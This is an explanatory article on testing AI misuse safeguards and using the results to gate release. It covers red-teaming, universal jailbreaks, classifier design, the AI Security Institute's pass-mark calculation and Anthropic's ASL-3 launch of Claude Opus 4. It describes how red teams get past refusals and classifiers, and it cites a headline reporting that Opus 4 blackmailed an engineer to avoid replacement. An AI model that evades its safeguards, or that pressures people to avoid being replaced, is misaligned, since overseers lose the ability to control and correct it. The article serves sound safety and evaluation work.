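# Testing AI safeguards against attack and deciding whether a model may be released

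## What a safeguard test is and how it can decide a release

A safeguard is anything that stops or limits dangerous use of an AI model, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests, a filter on its answers, or a ban on an account. A safeguard evaluation tests whether these measures still work when someone tries to defeat them. Companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run such tests before release or pay outsiders to run them. They focus on a few severe harms, mainly help with biological or chemical weapons and help with cyber attacks. A test serves as a release gate when the company holds the model back until the result is good enough.

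The idea of using test results to decide whether a model may be released dates from 2023. That year, Shevlane and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and use the results in decisions about training and release. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company policies of this kind by the end of the year. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the core of such a policy is that a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular measures at each one, and is prepared to pause if those measures are not in place.

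Until 2025, safeguards mattered less because models were too weak to help much with a weapon. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) quotes warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were close to dangerous levels of ability, and notes that Anthropic had since switched on stricter safeguards. According to a forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards. The post reports decent evidence for those safeguards at OpenAI and especially at Anthropic, almost no information from Google DeepMind, and only a mention of unspecified "filters" from xAI. Before launching such a model, its developer has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

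### Two tests, and why one is not enough

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when its safeguards are absent or switched off. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer every request. A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the version customers will use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the order its members typically follow. They test capabilities first. If the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, they add those safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

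Each result misleads without the other. That is the argument of Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. They set out four combinations:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak dangerous ability** | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the model | Release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
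| **Strong dangerous ability** | Release may be safe on the company's own servers, with restrictions and protection against theft of the model | No release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

Someone who sees only a model's refusals cannot tell which cell of the left-hand column it belongs in. The difference matters because in the lower cell, safety depends entirely on the safeguards, and an attacker who gets around them or steals the model gains something dangerous. Capability results alone show that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not whether it has any.

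Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refuse. To measure compliance, they had a language model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter marked as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. The verdict depends heavily on the threshold for dangerous ability. If 60% accuracy counts as too dangerous, o1 might be released with restrictions and GPT-4o should not be released. If the threshold is 80%, all four models pass on ability, and GPT-4o's high compliance rate becomes a warning about its successors. Bowen and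 colleagues offer the figures as an illustration, and 39 requests can support little more than that.

Developers have good reason to test both the model without its safeguards and the safeguards themselves, because neither test gives complete proof. Testers may fail to bring out an ability that the model has, or fail to find an attack that works, so each test gives only a lower bound on the harm. If complete proof were possible, a developer that proved a model harmless with its safeguards off would not need to prove that the safeguards work, and one that proved the safeguards hold could skip the other test. Bowen and colleagues argue that even then the extra result would help a company plan for its next model or for a safeguard failing.

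### The layers under test

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The one closest to the model is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals and rewards answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Further training can undo it, and users can get around it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. It worries developers more than a jailbreak that works on only one question, because an attacker who has it does not need to find a new one for each request.

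The next safeguard is a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the hypothetical service that Clymer and colleagues describe, one classifier checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and answer together before the user sees anything. Classifiers add some delay and produce false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Many of these requests come from working scientists, because their questions look most like the dangerous ones.

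A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a harmful purpose that becomes clear only over many exchanges. Developers therefore also monitor accounts over longer periods for signs such as repeated probing of a sensitive subject, though it is hard to distinguish abuse from research without intruding on people's privacy. If developers suspect misuse, they can suspend or ban the account or, in serious cases, report the user to the authorities. A ban achieves little if the user can immediately open a new account, so Clymer and colleagues pair bans with identity checks.

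Vetted access goes further by limiting a model, or its most sensitive abilities, to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A company may start with a small group of researchers and admit more people as its controls prove effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring gets harder as the group grows, and strict checks can shut out legitimate users.

Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards together so that an attacker must defeat all of them. It works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. If one trick gets past both the refusal training and the classifier, the classifier adds no protection against that trick. Developers therefore test safeguards individually to find where a weakness lies, and in combination to see what an attacker would face.

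*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, finds that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model itself and do not cover the full set, which also includes access controls and monitoring after release. The report calls for a separate verdict for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may carry different safeguards on different platforms. The difference is greatest for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, because the developer cannot enforce a filter or a ban on computers it does not control.

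### Who attacks, and with what

In a safeguard test, a red team of people or programs attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The red team may be employees, contractors, a government institute, or members of the public who collect a bounty for each weakness they report. Clymer and colleagues ask that red-teamers have at least the means of the criminals they stand in for, and a good incentive to succeed.

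Testers' findings depend heavily on how much access the developer gives them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access. A tester with black-box access can send requests and read answers, much like a customer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the model's parameters and the documents on how the company built it.

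Information and time matter too, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might do for a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
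- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest it for step changes in capability, and for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

Outside testers rarely get such generous terms. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation company Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

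Charnock and colleagues wrote about capability evaluations, but their reasoning probably applies more strongly to safeguards. A tester who knows how a classifier works can build an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. Criminals usually start without that knowledge, but there may be a great many of them, and they have months. Inside information is one way for a small team with a few days to compensate. It also leaves the team with a list of the classifier's weak points, which would help any attacker who obtained it.

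### Five steps from a rule to a verdict

A release decision requires more than test results. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes a five-step procedure for getting from results to a decision, and the institute's shorter companion post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, explains each step. To illustrate the steps, suppose a company has built a coding assistant that, with its safeguards off, could help an amateur break into a business's computer network.

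The company begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. Its usage policy already forbids users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks. The institute would have the company turn this rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The company would also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The attacker might be the "novice" described by Clymer and colleagues, a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The company assumes that this person uses an ordinary account and has not stolen the model. Anyone who reads the result can then see that passing the test doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a foreign intelligence service.

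The safeguards plan comes next and lists what will protect the deployed product. The institute sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards stop someone who is already using the model from getting harmful help. For the coding assistant, these are refusal training and a pair of classifiers. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the model at all, here through identity checks and bans. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. Here, the company offers a bounty for new jailbreaks and uses each one it receives to retrain its classifiers.

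In the third step, the company gathers evidence that the plan is sufficient. It hires an outside red team and gives it a set of harmful requests written by security specialists. It records the attack success rate, which is the share of these requests the team gets the assistant to fulfil, and how many hours the work took. It also tests the assistant with existing collections of harmful prompts and an automated attacker, and counts how many ordinary questions from network engineers the classifiers block. The institute emphasises the use of third parties in this step, either to produce the evidence or to check the developer's evidence.

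The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because people keep inventing jailbreaks and safeguards that hold in March may fail in June. Our imaginary company might commit to repeating the red-team exercise every quarter, and also after any external development that can let users draw new capabilities out of the model. The AI Security Institute counts the discovery of new ways to circumvent safeguards as one such development.

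Last, the company decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim it made at the start. It writes down the justification, shows it to outsiders who can criticise it, and ideally publishes a version with the sensitive parts removed. This document is called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Suppose the red team got a handful of its requests fulfilled after several days of work. Before the company can say whether it has met its requirement, it has to judge whether an amateur would have kept going that long and whether those few answers would have been enough to break into a network.

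The five steps usefully make the reasoning visible, but they leave the developer to decide the hardest part, which is how good is good enough. Clymer and colleagues have since shown how one might calculate a numerical pass mark. The GovAI report states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and companies' own policies often do not set a clear standard either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one developer down because its framework lists only "potential" ways of testing safeguards and does not specify what evidence would suffice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that in cyber security, too, each company has to work out for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

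### The decisions open to a developer

Policies and laws differ on what must follow a failed test. The options themselves are few:

- Release. The developer judges the remaining risk acceptable and opens the model to the public, normally while testing continues.
- Strengthen and retest. Engineers close the holes that the red team found, and the red team tries again.
- Release to vetted users. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, so that defenders could find and repair exposed systems first. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice to act responsibly.
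- Delay. The launch date moves because the safeguards need more work than the schedule allows.
- Halt. The company shelves the model, or stops training it further.
- Withdraw after release. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues the red team goes on searching after launch, and if new attacks push the estimated risk towards the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to a service that people already use. A company can do this only with a model on servers it controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it.

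## The UK AI Security Institute's worked example of a pass mark

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues from the AI Security Institute, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT published a worked example of how a developer could calculate a pass mark for its safeguards. They imagine a company whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm, and write out the safety case the company would need before release. They do not specify the type of harm, though a few passages mention pathogens.

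A red team can time its own attacks, but it cannot measure how many people would try, how long they would persist or how much damage a successful attack would do. Google DeepMind had pointed to the same gap a month earlier in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which said that red teaming can show how difficult it is to get at a dangerous ability, "but more research is needed to relate that to overall risk".

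Shah and colleagues describe two types of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that it could, and argues that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The imaginary company needs a red-teamed case, because its capability evaluations have already shown that the model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute's post introducing the example, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents this approach as one of several. A developer might instead argue that society can withstand the misuse, for instance because operators have hardened critical infrastructure.

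### The claim

The company has to show that, with its safeguards on, the assistant adds no more than an amount T of expected large-scale harm. Expected harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 deaths. T could be a number of deaths per year or a sum of money. Company policies usually describe risk in words such as "high", so the company first has to translate its wording into a value for T.

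The company then makes three claims. The first is that the model can push risk above T only by helping amateurs along one particular route to harm. The second is that the risk from this route stays below T as long as the safeguards remain on and the company follows its own procedures. The third is that the safeguards will remain on. Nearly all the testing and arithmetic is meant to support the second claim.

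### Timing the red team

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the company can use milder substitutes, but must then show that its safeguards are as strict with the substitutes as with the real requests. The company keeps the set from the engineers who build the safeguards so that they cannot tune the safeguards to the test.

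The red-teamers then try to get the requests fulfilled. They can start with whichever request looks easiest, word it however they like, and split it into parts. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The safeguards are holding if the curve stays nearly flat for weeks, but if it rises sharply on the third day, the red-teamer has probably found a universal jailbreak.

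Account bans are handled separately because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and its results would be erratic. In the main test, the company lets testers keep their accounts, tells them whenever they would have lost one, and adds a penalty to their time. Another red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. If getting a new account takes three days, the company adds six days to the curve for a tester who would have lost two accounts. Experts adjust the figure for methods that a criminal might use but a tester legally cannot.

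The test also has to account for repairs. The imaginary company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might get only a few useful answers before the jailbreak stops working, but a tester could make all the requests in an afternoon. The company's experts judge that an amateur could not use more than three answers in a day, so during the test the company also retrains after every three fulfilled requests.

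Finally, the company combines the individual curves into a single trend and extends it beyond the hours the testers worked. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult and recommend testing continuously, perhaps through a bounty programme, so that the company relies less on it.

### From hours of work to expected harm

The company now knows roughly how much time its safeguards cost an attacker. To turn this into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, where "uplift" means the extra harm that the assistant makes possible. An attempt, in their definition, is an amateur spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question. The expected harm per year is

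$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *p(t)* gives the chance that someone who has invested time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to invest. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers.

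The company works out *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the assistant's contribution, and this is the number it compares with T. (As printed, the formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve of the unprotected model. The definitions around it suggest that this is a slip.)

Safeguards enter through the success curve:

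$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The labels "pre" and "post" stand for the model before and after the company adds safeguards. *Q* is the number of harmful requests that an attacker makes per day, and *E(r)* is the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If the red team's curve shows that getting 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same point, with the same chance of success, on day 60. The safeguards reduce harm by using up attackers' time, so an attacker who gives up after six weeks never reaches that point.

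Taken literally, the formula can imply that the assistant prevents harm. If evading the safeguards takes long enough, attackers who keep trying waste so much time that their chance of success is lower than if they had never opened the assistant. A real attacker would probably carry on without it, so a cautious company would not let the safeguarded curve fall below the curve for a world without the assistant.

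Most of the inputs are judgements:

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, *a* | Experts' estimate |
| Damage per success, *D* | Experts' estimate |
| How long attackers persist, *f(t)* | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Experts' estimate, drawing on capability evaluations |
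| Harmful requests per day, *Q* | Experts' estimate, drawing on capability evaluations |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards, *E(r)* | Red-team measurement, adjusted for bans and extrapolated |

Clymer and colleagues also list six simplifying assumptions. These include that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

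### A toy calculation

The figures here are invented, and a single percentage stands in for all the curves.

Suppose 200 malicious actors a year attempt the harm. Access to the unprotected model raises each one's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. The model then adds 200 × 0.004 × 1,000 = 800 units of expected harm a year. The company has set T at 100, so it cannot release the model without safeguards.

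Suppose the red team's results imply that the safeguards deter 90% of this misuse. The remaining harm is 80 units a year, so the model passes. The pass mark is 87.5%, because deterring that share of the misuse would leave 100 of the 800 units, which is the most harm allowed.

The calculation also gives a deadline for repairs. Suppose that after release someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts deterrence from 90% to 50%. Harm now accumulates at a rate of 400 units a year instead of 80. If this happens once in the year and the company takes *d* days to fix it, the year's total is

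$$80 + (400 - 80) \times \frac{d}{365}$$

The total stays below 100 only if *d* is less than about 23 days. With two such jailbreaks a year, the company would have about 11 days for each. If a jailbreak defeated the safeguards completely, the company would have about 10 days.

Stronger safeguards at launch give the company more time to fix a jailbreak. If they deterred 95% of misuse, the normal rate would be 40 units a year, and the company could take about 61 days to fix the jailbreak that cuts deterrence to 50%. A company that only just passes before release has almost no time to fix one afterwards.

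### What should happen when the forecast crosses the threshold

Clymer and colleagues calculate their own deadline by simulating many attempts with random starting dates. The safeguards slow each attacker until a universal jailbreak appears. The attacker then continues from the same chance of success, but at the faster pace possible with an unprotected model. Risk rises gradually because most attackers still have weeks or months of work left. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross T.

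The toy calculation and the simulation both turn an estimate of harm into a number of days. The toy calculation is stricter because it applies the full 400 units a year from the first day. It also limits the total for a year, whereas the simulation tracks the level of risk as it rises.

The imaginary company gives itself one month to respond, a figure that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. Three months would pass before risk crossed T, so a month is short enough. Three policies put this into practice:

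- Before release, the company runs its capability and safeguard evaluations, and it does not launch if the estimated risk is above T.
- After release, red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks for months at a time. They search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets if an amateur could afford them.
- If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed T, the company has a month to strengthen the safeguards. If that fails, it restricts access to the assistant.

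The forecast extends a month ahead and accounts for the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers rehearse their response before launch, as in a fire drill.

The safety case is inconsistent about when the month begins. In the summary, it begins when the company sees risk rising towards T, but in the full version it begins when the company identifies risk above T, which would leave a dangerous assistant on sale while engineers worked on it. Only the summary's wording fits the promise to keep risk below T throughout, so a company that adopted the method would do well to write that version into its policy.

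Clymer and colleagues also assume in their simulation that a published jailbreak does not change how many people attempt the harm, or when. This looks too optimistic, because a jailbreak that made the news could well attract people who had never considered trying. Risk would then cross T in less than three months.

### Are the testers like the attackers?

The measured part of the calculation is only as reliable as the red team. Testers may be less skilled or less persistent than the attackers, or may get bored. Employees with shares in the company also have a reason to fail, since a successful attack could delay a launch.

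Clymer and colleagues address most of this through hiring and pay. They would choose contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them a bonus for success, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone who holds equity in the company. The result is also more cautious because testers can pick the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker has to get the answers their plan requires. Shah and colleagues go further and suggest loosening the safeguards during the test or telling the red team exactly how they work.

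These measures make it likely that the average tester is better than the average amateur. That may matter less than it seems, because amateurs can copy other people's jailbreaks. After release, far more people look for jailbreaks, many of them with no harmful purpose, and if one skilled enthusiast publishes a universal jailbreak, every amateur can use it. Testing before release cannot reproduce this, and failing to find a jailbreak is only limited evidence that none exists. Clymer and colleagues' main answer is to keep testing after release, and the safety case is much weaker without that testing.

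The calculation also covers only amateurs with less than $30,000. The argument relies on expert judgement for the claim that nobody else could use the model to push risk above T. If the model gave a trained scientist substantial help, the calculation would not include the resulting harm.

### Rare disasters

In the toy calculation, the safeguarded model leads to 0.08 extra successful attacks a year, or one every twelve or thirteen years. If the true rate were three times as high, the company would be far over its limit but would still most likely see no attack for several years. Several years without an attack after launch would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate was right.

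An average also doesn't show how large the worst event could be. The model would score the same 80 units a year if a success happened on average once in 1,250 years and caused 100,000 units of harm. A government might reasonably worry much more about the larger event, particularly if society could not recover from it. To distinguish the two cases, a developer could set a separate limit, alongside T, on the chance of any event above a certain size.

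Clymer and colleagues concede that their method suits slow harms best. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can cause the damage within days of finding a jailbreak, a month is too long to wait. They leave such cases as an open question. The method also works less well when there are many routes to harm, as in cyber attacks, because no set of requests can cover them all. For these, they suggest testing on tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work, because attackers who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with the rest.

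### Guessing the number of attackers

The verdict in this toy example is sensitive to its inputs. With 240 attackers instead of 200, the safeguarded model causes 96 units of harm a year. It still passes, but the company has less than four days to fix the jailbreak that cuts deterrence to 50%. With 260 attackers, the model fails even before anyone publishes a jailbreak. No specialist could claim to know the number of would-be attackers to within 30%, which is the difference between 200 and 260.

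Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that developers can choose cautious numbers. They also warn that with too much caution, evaluations "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden companies for no benefit. Their defence is partly reasonable, because writing the numbers down lets an outsider object to a particular one. An outsider can't do that when a company says only that it has weighed the risks. But when the result is close to T, developers cannot use the model to settle whether to release.

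Later work has tried to improve the estimates used in similar calculations, mostly for cyber attacks, which have a long record of real incidents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, and uses experts' judgements to link these factors to a model's benchmark scores. It accounts for AI increasing the number of attacks and helping attackers reach richer, better-defended victims. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, so their method would miss this kind of harm unless the experts included it in their estimates.

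*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by GovAI, includes a pilot survey in which security experts and successful forecasters considered what would happen if advanced AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Their median estimates of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates can support the view that the danger deserves testing, but they are too loose for a company to tell whether its risk is at 80 or 120 when the limit is 100.

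Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) come closest to calculating a pass mark in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimate that public access to a model able to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To stay under a benchmark of $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. The estimate assumes that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimated harm scales with that cost, so the permitted access would be about 7% at the low end of the range and about 0.7% at the high end.

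Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages have little support. They chose the values for the effect of safeguards themselves, without a source, and left out any benefit that defenders get from the same model. They say they are confident only that fully public access exceeds the benchmark, and they do not offer the calculation as a rule for release. Red-team timings like those Clymer and colleagues propose could replace some of the assumed values.

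Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed, or how much harm they do. Experts can still give estimates, but there is no record to check them against, which is a serious problem for any safety case about biological weapons.

Experiments could replace at least one of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should directly measure uplift, meaning how much more harm people can do with an advanced model than with conventional tools. Such studies would give the company evidence about the gap between its success curves with and without the assistant, but not about how many people want to cause the harm.

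### Who sets the threshold

In the example, the company chooses T, picks the experts, pays the red team and writes the safety case. The arithmetic does not prevent it from choosing a T that its model will pass.

A legislator who wanted a T for expected harm would have to set it separately from the existing legal definitions of catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion benchmark from laws in California and New York, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But California's figure applies to a single incident, while T is an average over a year. Most of the $68 billion in their estimate comes from large numbers of small crimes, none of which is a catastrophe in the legal sense.

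T also applies to one assistant at a time, so ten companies could each stay just below it and together add nearly ten times T in harm. The choice of baseline matters too, because if rival models already help attackers, the world without the new assistant is more dangerous and the assistant's contribution looks smaller. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) addresses this by considering both the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Anterola and colleagues favour a common minimum for all companies, partly because a developer with a weak threshold puts pressure on stricter rivals to relax theirs.

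### Has anyone used it?

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published such a calculation for the misuse of a model it had released. Anthropic's February report considers many of the same factors, including the model's abilities, the safeguards, and the danger from publicly known universal jailbreaks. Its summary puts the risk of someone using the models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". A reader cannot compare "very low" with a threshold or use it to work out how quickly the company must repair a jailbreak, though for biology a verdict in words may be more honest than an unsupported figure.

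*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers at a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, finds "significant limitations" in the way AI alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case from established safety engineering. It addresses the wider body of work on advanced AI and offers its own worked case on deceptive models and weapons-related capabilities. A weakness of the Institute's misuse example is that it lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for several of its most important claims, such as that the requests are representative and that the model's inputs are conservative.

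Events have also cast doubt on the claim that safeguards will remain in place. Clymer and colleagues support it by pointing to the company's procedures and to the lack of outsiders with both the means and a motive to remove the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, even though no outsider had removed them. Contractors may be much less likely than the public to attempt an attack, so the added risk may have been small. Still, a red team that tested the version with working classifiers would have learned nothing about those chats, and a company relying on the calculation would need to check regularly that its safeguards are running everywhere it assumes they are.

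## Claude Opus 4 and the first release under Anthropic's stricter safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced the model's safeguards and called them "precautionary and provisional". Opus 4 was the company's first model to launch under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires once a model crosses certain capability thresholds. ASL-3 includes a security standard against theft of the model's parameters and a deployment standard against misuse by people who have access to the model.

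The threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses the threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, make or use such a weapon.

### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to launch under the older ASL-2 protections, but had improved at some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed and expected to find faults that only using them would reveal.

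Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it behaved unlike any model they had tested. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that in a test of bioweapons planning, Opus 4 raised participants' success rate 2.5-fold, just below the ASL-3 threshold. In an interview reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to try to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

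Anthropic was still evaluating the model at launch and said it might go back to ASL-2 if the results were reassuring. Waiting for proof of danger would have meant selling the model under the weaker protections in the meantime. If the model was dangerous, that would have been a worse mistake than applying stricter protections it didn't need.

### What the deployment standard demanded

The standard asks for safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. It sets seven criteria:

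| Criterion | What Anthropic has to show | What it offered for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped how an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model | Work with biosecurity experts; the details are secret |
| Defence in depth | Each layer can catch attempts that get past another | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring |
| Red-teaming | Attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help | Large tests of earlier classifiers, plus tests of release candidates |
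| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to the danger | Retraining the classifiers on reported jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | It says in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and reviews that evidence regularly | Monitoring of past traffic, a bounty, a watch on black markets |
| Trusted users | People with looser safeguards face other controls that are equally strong | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
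| Third-party environments | The other criteria also hold where a partner hosts the model | The same classifiers and access rules; the full documentation is secret |

None of the standard's seven criteria contains a number. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company's public argument that it had met the standard, adopts a "largely qualitative" reading. Under that reading, the company has to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet measure the risk of catastrophe by this route with any confidence, so it did not attempt the kind of calculation in the worked example that the AI Security Institute published the same month.

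Biological risk is hard to estimate, so this is reasonable, but "significant" can cover almost any result. Anthropic rejects stricter readings, such as guarding against every conceivable path or stopping every attack, as disproportionate. It could have chosen a standard in between, such as requiring that a universal jailbreak take at least, say, 100 hours of skilled work to find. That test would have been demanding, and it would have been clear if the safeguards failed it.

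### Why universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's experts expected an amateur's weapons project to take weeks or months and to need dozens of answers from the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the new safeguards, says that answers give significant help only if they are specific, cover the vast majority of the steps, and are reliable, because an amateur cannot check them. The classifiers therefore do not have to keep every isolated fact from users, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. A universal jailbreak, however, can meet all three conditions.

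There was also a historical reason. When Anthropic wrote the standard, anyone could find a universal jailbreak for a leading model with little effort, and Anthropic saw ending this as the standard's main purpose.

An amateur might instead obtain a good plan in one sitting and then carry it out over months without the model. Anthropic admits that it has no confident view of how likely this is, and it left such cases out of its main analysis. The software developer Simon Willison raised a related objection to the experiments, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. His objection is strongest for an attacker who already knows most of the steps, but the threshold concerns people who know few of them, which makes Anthropic's focus easier to defend.

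### Two attempts to break the classifiers

A Constitutional Classifier takes its name from its "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic has a language model write many examples of each, disguises some of them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifier on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

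Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions about CBRN weapons. An automated grader passed an answer if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. Participants received a description of the system, learned which of their answers had passed, and could try once more.

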